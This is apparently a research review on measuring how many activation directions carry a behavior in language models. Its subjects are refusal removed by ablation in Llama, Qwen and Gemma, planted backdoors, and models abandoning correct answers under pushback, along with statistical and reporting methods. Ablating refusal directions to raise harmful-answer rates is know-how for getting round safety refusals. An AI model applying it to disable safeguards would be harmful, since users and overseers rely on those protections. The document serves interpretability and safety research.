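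The choice of which directions to remove matters a great deal in Qwen. After Nakamura removed the first singular direction, the model still refused 92% of requests. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing the difference in means from Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 1% to 65%. The two measures differ, but the gap between the results is too large for that to be the main reason.

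*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* also compares ways of finding several directions. After removing one, three and five directions found with the paper's own method, the model answered 77%, 75% and 96% of harmful requests. With directions trained as a refusal cone, it answered 67%, 72% and 72%. The stated errors are about 5 points. If an experimenter requires the model to answer at least 70% of harmful requests, the count is one direction with the first method and three with the second. At a threshold of 90%, the count is five with the first method, while the second gives no count because it never reaches the threshold.

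### When removing more directions brings the behavior back

In Llama, refusals rose from 80% to 92% when Nakamura removed five directions instead of three. An experimenter who tested only k = 5 would have found no difference from removing random directions, which left refusals at 93%.

The rebound is probably not just noise. Every k used the same 100 requests, so the rebound can be tested by comparing how many requests changed outcome in each direction. Refusals rose from 80 to 92. At most 20 requests can have changed from an answer to a refusal, in which case 8 changed the other way. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4% of the time, and any other split that fits the data would be rarer. But this is weaker evidence than the same result from a single planned comparison, because the rebound is one of five steps in the curve.

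A behavior can return in this way when one of the removed directions had been suppressing it. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ − x₃ exceeds 0.5, and a harmful request sets the three coordinates to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The sum is 0.9, so the model refuses. Removing x₁ lowers the sum to 0.3, and the model answers. Removing x₃ as well raises it to 0.6, and the model refuses again until the experimenter also removes x₂.

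Nakamura removed each of the first five directions in Llama separately. The model refused 84% of requests with the first removed, 99% with the second removed, and 94% with any one of the other three removed. Nakamura attributes the rebound to removing the first direction together with the second and a weak one, but accepts that other explanations fit the data. Separate tests are poorly suited to finding a direction that opposes refusal, because a model that already refuses 97% of requests has little room to refuse more. Starting with all five removed and restoring them one at a time would be more informative.

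When a curve is not monotone, k(τ) has two reasonable definitions. At a threshold of 85%, Llama first meets the requirement at k = 1, fails it at k = 5 and meets it again from k = 10 onward. The first crossing fits the definition of the necessity rank, which requires only that some subspace of that size works. The last crossing is more useful to someone who plans to remove directions in this order and wants to know when it is safe to stop.

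When Nakamura removed 20 directions from a wider band of Llama's layers, from 30% to 85% of the way through the model, no refusals remained, compared with 10% for the narrow band. The count at a 5% threshold is therefore at most 20 for the wide band and at most 50 for the narrow one.

A threshold is too lenient if removing random directions is enough to meet it. Removing 20 random directions from Llama reduced refusals to 87%, so a count at a 90% threshold provides little evidence about the chosen directions. Small models may need a stricter threshold. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removing random directions from Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of harmful requests answered from 22% to 45%, whereas removing up to ten random directions from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions had no effect on refusals.

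### Measuring the behavior

L(k) also depends on how the experimenter tests whether a behavior is still present. For a fixed planted reply, the simplest test is an exact string match. The probability of the reply's first token is a more sensitive measure. For their language-switching trigger, Kulumba and colleagues similarly used the difference between the scores for French and English, because it is continuous and reflects the switch directly.

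The two measures can give different counts for the same model. Suppose the log odds of the planted reply over the usual one start at 9, and each removed direction lowers them by 2. If the model always writes the most likely token, the planted reply appears on every prompt until the log odds turn negative:

| k | Log odds | Probability of planted reply | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99.99% | 100% |
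| 3 | 3 | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 100% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | 0% |
| 6 | −3 | 4.7% | 0% |

At a 5% threshold, the count is five when measured by exact match and six when measured by probability. If the threshold is instead a halving of the log odds, the count is three. The difference between five and six matters in practice because a model that samples its tokens would still give the planted reply about a quarter of the time at k = 5.

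Neither measure is enough if the behavior can begin differently or return later in the response. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found a clear case in refusal. They studied ablation at the last layer's output, where the effect of removing a direction r has an exact formula. Apart from a positive factor that does not change which token is most likely, the token scores become

new scores = old scores − √d · cos(h, r) · f

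where d is the number of dimensions and f is a fixed list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The direction determines which tokens gain or lose, and the cosine determines by how much.

This formula also explains why ablation often changes answers to harmless prompts. Activations at the last layer share a large average component, whatever the prompt. If r overlaps with that component, the cosine is far from zero on harmless prompts too. Dang and Ngo therefore remove r's component along the average direction for harmless prompts before ablating r. This method, which they call centered ablation, still removes only one direction.

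In Gemma-2-9B, centered ablation removed the opening words of refusals, but 116 of the 240 responses to harmful requests were still deflections. Some started with "Here's the thing" and then explained that the request was harmful. A classifier applied to the whole response labeled only about 14% harmful, compared with 2% before ablation. One direction is therefore enough to remove refusal from this model when refusal is measured by the first token, but not when it is measured by the content of the response.

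The edit was strongest at the first generated token, where a refusal normally begins. The cosine between the centered direction and the activations was 0.27 there and between 0.09 and 0.13 afterward. Dang and Ngo also looked for a direction that separates deflecting responses from compliant ones. Removing it alone left harmful answers at about their original rate. Switching between the two directions according to the model's current state gave a rate of 14.2%, about the same as centered ablation alone in that run (13.3%). They conclude that no single direction at the last layer carries the deflection. But switching removes only one direction at a time, so the test does not rule out a count of two.

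Keyword and content measures can disagree widely, as they do for Llama-3.1-8B. After centered ablation, only 3% of responses had a refusal phrase in the first 200 characters, compared with 47% after ordinary ablation of the difference in means. At a 5% threshold, the keyword count for this model is one at the last layer, whereas Nakamura's directions gave 50 in the middle layers, though the prompts and keywords also differed. But the classifier judged only 63% of the responses after centered ablation harmful. The other 37% are not all refusals, because a vague or failed attempt to comply doesn't count as harmful either. A count based on harmful answers therefore measures something different from one based on refusals, even at the same threshold.

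Judges that read the whole text can disagree too, especially when ablation has damaged the model. Ordinary ablation made Gemma-2-9B repeat itself on half of the requests. On 120 of these repetitive outputs, the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, labeled 1.7% as harmful, while the safety model Llama-Guard-3-8B labeled 98.3% as harmful. As a result, the overall share of harmful answers was 15% by HarmBench and 65% by Llama Guard. If the threshold is that the model must answer half of the requests, one direction is enough by Llama Guard but not by HarmBench. When Dang and Ngo counted repetitive outputs as failures, the two judges gave 14% and 16%.

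This casts some doubt on the count of one for Gemma in Nakamura's sweep, because repetitive text usually contains no refusal keywords. The sweep used different layers and directions from Dang and Ngo's experiment, and removing random directions did no such harm, but only checking the text itself could settle the question.

Nakamura compared the refusal keywords with a language-model judge on 150 Llama responses and reports 100% agreement. But the same passage describes seven responses that contained a refusal keyword and that the judge considered compliant, which would make the agreement about 95%. The check covered only the unmodified model and the removal of three or five directions, not the larger values of k, where refusals disappeared and damage was most likely.

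Similar problems affect the attack success rate of planted backdoors. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on invalid measurements. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply "I cannot help with that request", and after ablation the model replies "This is something I'm unable to do". Scoring by exact match gives 0% leftover behavior, although the user still gets no answer. When measuring removal, the experimenter can avoid this by sorting responses into normal answers, planted replies, variants of the planted reply and broken text. The count is then the smallest k at which normal answers are about as common as they are without the trigger.

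The choice of which responses to count can reverse the direction of a result. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects, a behavior that is neither a planted backdoor nor refusal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain objections caused more switches to a wrong answer than emotional ones did (odds ratio for emotional versus plain, 0.41). When they also counted responses that withdrew the answer without giving another, the odds ratio rose to 1.47, but this reversed difference was not statistically significant.

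Their work also shows that a direction's significant effect on a behavior doesn't establish how many dimensions carry it. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one direction from every layer reduced switches to a wrong answer from 17.8% to 13.0%. The direction clearly affects the behavior, but nearly three quarters of the switches remained, so one direction is not enough at any threshold that requires the behavior to fall by half.

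### The rate on clean prompts as a floor

A model can show the behavior without the trigger, as the BadMagic model does, so the natural lower limit for a threshold is c, the rate of the behavior on clean versions of the same prompts, rather than zero. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* measured this rate on 100 prompts for each of several planted backdoors.

These 2026 experiments used models that write by filling in masked tokens instead of working from left to right. The rate was 0% in every case except a backdoor that makes LLaDA-8B comply with harmful requests. There it was 18%, because the model already complied with some of them.

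The experimenter can take the floor into account by measuring only the excess:

excess(k) = (L(k) − c) / (L(0) − c)

The excess is 100% before any removal and 0% when the trigger no longer makes a difference. Suppose the LLaDA backdoor worked on 90% of triggered prompts, and removing some directions reduced this to 22%. The excess would be (22 − 18)/(90 − 18), or 5.6%, so nearly all of the trigger's effect would be gone despite the 22% leftover rate. Dividing by L(0) − c also makes behaviors comparable when they start at different rates. Without this division, a behavior that starts at 60% meets a threshold of 50% after a very small change.

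Ablation can also change c, the rate on clean prompts, so the experimenter should measure it before and after. If the clean rate rises and the triggered rate falls to match it, the trigger has stopped working but the model has become worse. For refusal, the closest equivalent of c is the refusal rate on harmless requests, but these are different prompts, so differences in topic or wording can affect the rate.

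### How many prompts a threshold needs

A measured rate of 0% does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the behavior appears on none of n prompts, the upper end of the usual 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

If none of 100 prompts shows the behavior, the upper confidence bound on the leftover rate is 3.7%, so an experiment of that size cannot establish a rate below 1%. Establishing a rate below 1% would take about 380 prompts without a single case, and a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,840.

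The same interval shows how secure the counts in the refusal sweep are. At k = 50, Llama refused 3 of 100 requests, which meets a threshold of 5%, but the interval extends to 8%. At k = 20, Qwen refused only one, and its interval still extends to 5.4%. If the whole interval has to lie below 5%, neither model has a count within the tested range. To meet that stricter rule with a measured rate p below the threshold τ, the experimenter needs at least

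n = z² τ(1 − τ) / (τ − p)²

prompts. At τ = 5%, this is about 115 prompts for a measured rate of 1%, and about 460 for a rate of 3%. The closer the curve comes to the threshold without crossing it, the more prompts it takes to tell which side it is on.

The floor has its own sampling error. The BadMagic model's clean rate was 2.5% on 200 prompts, with an interval of 1.1% to 5.7%, so leftover rates of 2% and 5% would both be compatible with complete removal.

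Choosing k on the test prompts makes the count too low. Suppose five subspaces of the same size all have a true leftover rate of 8%, and the threshold is 5%. On 100 prompts, each has an 18% chance of producing five or fewer leftover cases and so appearing to pass. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 63%. Testing all five on the same prompts usually lowers this figure because their results are correlated, but the best result still tends to look better than it is. As with DAS, a separate set of test prompts removes this bias.

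The bias grows with the number of candidates. Aamir and Bin Adil searched 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B for one whose output predicts whether the model will give up its answer. The best head reached an AUC of 0.840, where guessing gives 0.5. But when they shuffled the labels, the best head still reached 0.821 or more in about 5% of the shuffles. They also fixed their criteria before collecting data, which prevents experimenters from choosing the threshold that gives the count they prefer.

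These formulas treat every prompt as an independent trial. Twenty requests in five wordings each provide less evidence than 100 separate requests, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore resample whole questions to compute their intervals. Their interval for the drop from 17.8% to 13.0% is 1.2 to 8.3 percentage points.

Numerical precision can also affect which responses count. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, between 10% and 12% of the outcome labels changed. Many of these changes may cancel out in the overall rate, but if a curve passes close to the threshold, a second run could give a different count. Both runs should therefore use the same precision.

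## A small model in which the methods give different counts

Researchers rarely apply every method to the same behavior at the same site, so when two published counts differ, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the models or the methods. We can calculate every count by hand in an invented model with four coordinates and see why any two differ.

The site is a single vector h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), and the output depends on nothing else. On every clean prompt, h is (0, 0, 0, 0). The trigger adds (3, 0, ±6, 0) on half of the prompts and (0, 3, ±6, 0) on the other half. The sign of the 6 is random, with plus and minus equally common in both halves. The log odds of the planted behavior are

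z = −3 + 2 max(h₁, 0) + 2 max(h₂, 0) + 3h₄

and its rate is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On clean prompts z is −3, which gives a rate of 4.7%. On triggered prompts z is 3, which gives 95.3%, so the trigger's whole effect on the log odds is 6. The third coordinate moves a lot but does not appear in the formula. The fourth appears in the formula, but the trigger never moves it.

The table gives the counts for an experimenter who accepts up to 10% leftover behavior, except in the last row.

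| Method | Count | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum, 80% cut-off | 1 | Third coordinate |
| Spectrum, 95% cut-off | 3 | First three coordinates |
| Centered spectrum, 95% cut-off | 2 | Third coordinate and (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Removing one difference in means after another | None | Stalls after (1, 1, 0, 0), at 50% |
| Removing singular directions in order of size | 3 | First three coordinates |
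| Removing directions within the first two coordinates | 2 | Both coordinates |
| Copying the difference in means | 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Removing one learned direction, 15% accepted | 1 | About (0.60, 0.60, 0, 0.54) |

### Movement that has no effect

The first coordinate changes by 3 on half of the prompts, so its mean square is 9/2 = 4.5. The second coordinate's mean square is also 4.5, and the third's is 36. Products of different coordinates average to zero, so these three numbers are the spectrum. They add up to 45, so the third coordinate accounts for 80% of the total.

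An 80% cut-off therefore gives a count of one, but that direction has no effect on the output. Removing it from a triggered run leaves the rate at 95.3%, and copying it into a clean run leaves the rate at 4.7%. The 95% cut-off gives a count of three, but only two directions affect the output. Both errors come from the third coordinate, and either intervention reveals them.

Centering causes a different error because it removes the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), which can start the behavior on its own. The difference in means is (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0), and subtracting it from every row leaves a spectrum of 36, 4.5 and 0. Copying the two remaining directions turns the clean state into (1.5, −1.5, ±6, 0) or its mirror image, which gives a rate of only 50%.

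Because the uncentered spectrum has two equal values, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane of the first two coordinates fits the data equally well, and a program may return the coordinate axes or the two diagonals. If the experimenter copies singular directions in order of size, the behavior reaches its full rate at two directions when the diagonal (1, 1, 0, 0) comes second, and at three otherwise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that evidence for a subspace does not establish the meaning of a single direction in it.

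### One direction to start the behavior, two to stop it

Removing the difference-in-means direction turns (3, 0, ±6, 0) into (1.5, −1.5, ±6, 0). The log odds become −3 + 3 + 0 = 0, so the rate is 50%. On the other half of the prompts, the first two coordinates become (−1.5, 1.5), and the rate is also 50%. Removing this direction always makes the difference in means zero, so repeating the procedure gives no second direction.

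Averaging over only the prompts where the behavior persists does not help. Each prompt now has an even chance of showing the behavior, so the prompts that show it come from both halves about equally, and their average difference is again close to zero. The top singular vector of the remaining differences is the useless third coordinate. The procedure finds (1, −1, 0, 0) only after that, and removing it brings the rate back to 4.7%.

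Choosing a different direction within the first two coordinates would not have reduced the number of removals needed. Removing a direction at an angle α to the first coordinate, with α between 0° and 90°, changes the log odds to −3 + 6 sin²α on one half of the prompts and 3 − 6 sin²α on the other. These are opposite numbers, so the two rates always average 50%. Angles outside this range do worse. The necessity count within the two coordinates that the trigger uses is therefore two.

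Copying the same difference-in-means direction into a clean run gives (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0). The log odds are −3 + 3 + 3 = 3, the same as with the trigger, so the sufficiency count is one.

The max functions cause this disagreement. Copying puts 1.5 into both coordinates, and the two positive values add up. Removal leaves 1.5 in one coordinate and −1.5 in the other, but the max function discards the negative value, so it can't cancel the positive one. If the log odds were −3 + 2h₁ + 2h₂ + 3h₄ instead, removing the diagonal would return the rate to 4.7%, and both methods would count one dimension.

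The experimenter can detect the problem by copying the complement, which is everything except the diagonal, into a clean run. This raises the log odds by 3, so the diagonal cannot be the only direction that matters. The effects of the two parts, 6 and 3, do not add up to the effect of the whole state, which is 6. The additive rule of Tanyel and Ayvaz does not hold here because it is a first-order approximation for smooth functions, and this function has kinks at the clean state.

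*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains such asymmetries with logic gates. If a component responds when either of two inputs is active (an OR gate), copying in one input is enough to switch it on, but removing one leaves the other working. If it needs both inputs (an AND gate), removing one is enough to switch it off, but copying in only one does nothing. The example here resembles an OR gate, except that each prompt uses only one coordinate, whereas both inputs to the paper's gate are active on the same prompt.

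Results for individual prompts can distinguish these two cases. Removing the first coordinate lowers the rate to 4.7% on half of the prompts and leaves it at 95.3% on the rest. If every prompt had two redundant signals, removing either one would leave the behavior nearly intact on all of them. The 50% average does not reveal the split, because removing the diagonal gives the same average with every prompt at 50%.

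In this example, a DAS sweep like the one in *The Confidence Manifold* could match the whole-state effect at k = 1 and so fail to show that stopping the behavior takes two directions.

### What a learned direction does with the idle coordinate

The fourth coordinate is dormant in the sense of Makelov and colleagues, and a method that optimizes for effect will use it. Take a direction d = (a, a, 0, c) of length one. On a triggered prompt, the component along d is 3a, so copying it into a clean run gives (3a², 3a², 0, 3ac) and raises the log odds by

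12a² + 9ac

The effect is largest at about d = (0.65, 0.65, 0, 0.40), where it equals 3 + √19.125, or about 7.37. Copying the whole state has an effect of only 6. Copying along this d sets the fourth coordinate to 0.77, although that coordinate is zero in both runs.

Copying the complement is not a reliable test in this model. Under the first-order rule, the complement would have a negative effect, but its effect is about +1.2. The excess is visible only in a direct comparison with the whole state.

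Training toward the whole-state effect removes the excess but does not identify the right direction. The difference in means and a direction near (0.49, 0.49, 0, 0.73) both have an effect of exactly 6, although the second has more than half of its squared length in the idle coordinate. Training could end at either, depending on the random starting point.

Removal has the same weakness. On prompts that use the first coordinate, removing the direction (0.60, 0.60, 0, 0.54) from a triggered run lowers the first coordinate from 3 to 1.93 and the fourth to −0.96. The log odds become −3 + 3.86 − 2.88 = −2.02, for a rate of 11.7%. The other prompts give the same rate by symmetry. Removing one direction within the two coordinates that the trigger uses can lower the rate only to 50%. This direction lowers it further because it also suppresses the behavior through the fourth coordinate, which the trigger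 does not change. At a threshold of 15%, the count therefore drops from two to one.

This case is harder to notice because the log odds fall by 5.02, less than the drop of 6 from restoring the whole clean state. The experimenter has to look at the direction itself. About 29% of its squared length lies outside the span of the trigger differences, so restricting the search to that span excludes the direction.

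Learned and untrained directions also give different results in real models. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies how Qwen2.5-3B chooses between values that belong to different "mental spaces", one of which is an image. This behavior is an ability rather than a planted backdoor or refusal. Copying along the difference in means at layer 34 switched the choice on 58.3% of held-out items, the same rate as copying along a random direction. A subspace of at most four dimensions, learned with DAS, gave full control.

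The difference in means may have missed directions that the model uses, as it misses (1, −1, 0, 0) in the example, or DAS may have found a pathway that the model does not normally use. Success on held-out items does not distinguish these explanations. Comparing the effect of the learned subspace with that of the whole state at layer 34 would help distinguish them.

### The three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a check that researchers can report beside any learned effect:

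1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Use the site alone or together with one other region of the layer, whichever has the larger effect on the training pairs. At a complete cut, this equals the total effect of replacing the input.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the interval for this ratio lies above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
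3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

In every case, the experimenter also repeats the learned patch while holding later attention patterns fixed at their values from the unpatched run. This measures how much of the effect depends on changing what later positions attend to. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair.

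The next table shows the check applied to cross-entropy DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B for the earlier film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Effects are multiples of the total effect.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
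| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last layer's output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | at most 0.0004 | – | 0.006 |

At "sweet", the learned direction has no more effect than the model itself transfers. The ratio of 0.62 is not evidence against the direction, since the reference may include a second region. Fixing attention removes the excess at "cherished" but not the excess at the last layer's output, because no attention follows that output. At "I", whole-state patching has almost no effect, so the small learned effect there provides little information about the model.

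In the four-coordinate example, the output depends only on the site, so the reference is 6. The learned direction with an effect of 7.37 has a ratio of 1.23 to the reference, and the check flags it. The direction (0.49, 0.49, 0, 0.73) has a ratio of 1 and passes. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the check measures the size of an effect and not whether the direction is right. They also leave open what the reference should be for edits such as ablation.

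### What a full report of a count contains

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. The same could easily happen with two dimension counts if their reports don't give the method used for each.

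The report should specify the layers and token positions, the mix of prompts, and whether the intervention sets a component to zero or to its value in another run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats every patching score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim.

If 90% of the prompts in the four-coordinate model use the first coordinate and 10% use the second, the difference in means is (2.7, 0.3, 0, 0). Removing this direction leaves the behavior on 14% of prompts instead of 50%. An experimenter who accepts up to 15% would report a count of one, although the behavior remains on 95% of the prompts that use the second coordinate.

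Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the model's output scores. They most trust the difference between the scores of the wanted and unwanted answers, but warn that a patch can improve it by damaging the model in a way that makes the unwanted answer less likely.

Averages of a continuous metric can also mislead. In the example, copying along (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 gives (3, 3, 3, 0) when the third coordinate rises and (−1, −1, −1, 0) when it falls. The log odds increase by 12 in the first case and by 0 in the second, so the average effect is 6, the same as for copying the whole state. But the rate is only 52%, compared with 95.3% for the trigger, so reporting the rate beside the log odds reveals the difference. Restricting the search to the span of the trigger differences would not exclude this direction, because it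 lies within that span.

A curve of accuracy against the number of dimensions shows how much each added direction contributes, which a single count does not. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies how a model represents numbers when it adds and subtracts, at least states its rule for choosing a count. It compares DAS subspaces of 16, 22 and 32 dimensions and takes the smallest that keeps 90% of the accuracy at 32. Sixteen dimensions fell short in two of four conditions, and 22 passed in all four. The paper didn't test 17 to 21, so the smallest count that passes in all four conditions could be anywhere from 17 to 22.

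The effect of an intervention doesn't always level off as dimensions are added. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a permutation test to choose 1,180 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B for an ability that the model shows without fine-tuning. Patching and ablation became steadily more effective between 64 and 2,048 dimensions, and the learned subspaces outperformed random ones of the same size throughout. These results suggest that the learned subspaces matter for the ability, but they don't single out 1,180 as the number of dimensions it needs.

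**Intervals.** Each point on the curve needs a confidence interval, and the interval has to allow for how the experimenter collected the data. For any score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a simple interval with a half-width of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 tests and δ = 5%, this is 4.3 percentage points. It is valid only if the experimenter fixed n in advance. Someone who keeps adding prompts until a subspace passes needs an interval that holds at every stopping point, and the simplest version has a half-width of 9.5 points at 1,000 tests. A method that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

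One of Asiaee's scores expresses recovery as a share of the full effect and caps it at 100%. The direction with an effect of 7.37 would therefore score the same as the difference in means, so the score is unsuitable for learned subspaces without a second number beside it.

The curve should show the whole-state effect at the same site, so that readers can see where a subspace falls short of it or exceeds it. The rule in *Beyond the Readout* instead uses the 32-dimensional subspace as its reference. If that subspace recovers only part of what the whole state transfers, 90% of its accuracy is a lower threshold than 90% of the whole state's accuracy.

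Random directions switched 58.3% of the choices in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. Without this control, switching more than half of the choices would look like partial success. For its additive steering tests, the paper compares each result with the spread over several random draws, because one draw can be unusually weak or strong.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses 15 random two-dimensional subspaces per layer as its control. In the three models tested, removing the learned subspaces had 24 to 319 times as large an effect as removing the random ones. Part of this gap may exist only because removing the learned subspaces changed the activations more, so a second control should match the size of the change, as Kim and colleagues' control for refusal did.

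Choosing directions, choosing k and measuring the final score each need their own prompts. *Beyond the Readout* divides its examples into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing before pairing them, so no example appears in two sets. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on different kinds of input and reporting the cases that fail. In the four-coordinate model, an experimenter who saw only prompts of the first kind would remove the first coordinate and measure a rate of 4.7% on any number of new prompts of that kind, although the rate on prompts of the second kind would still be 95.3%.
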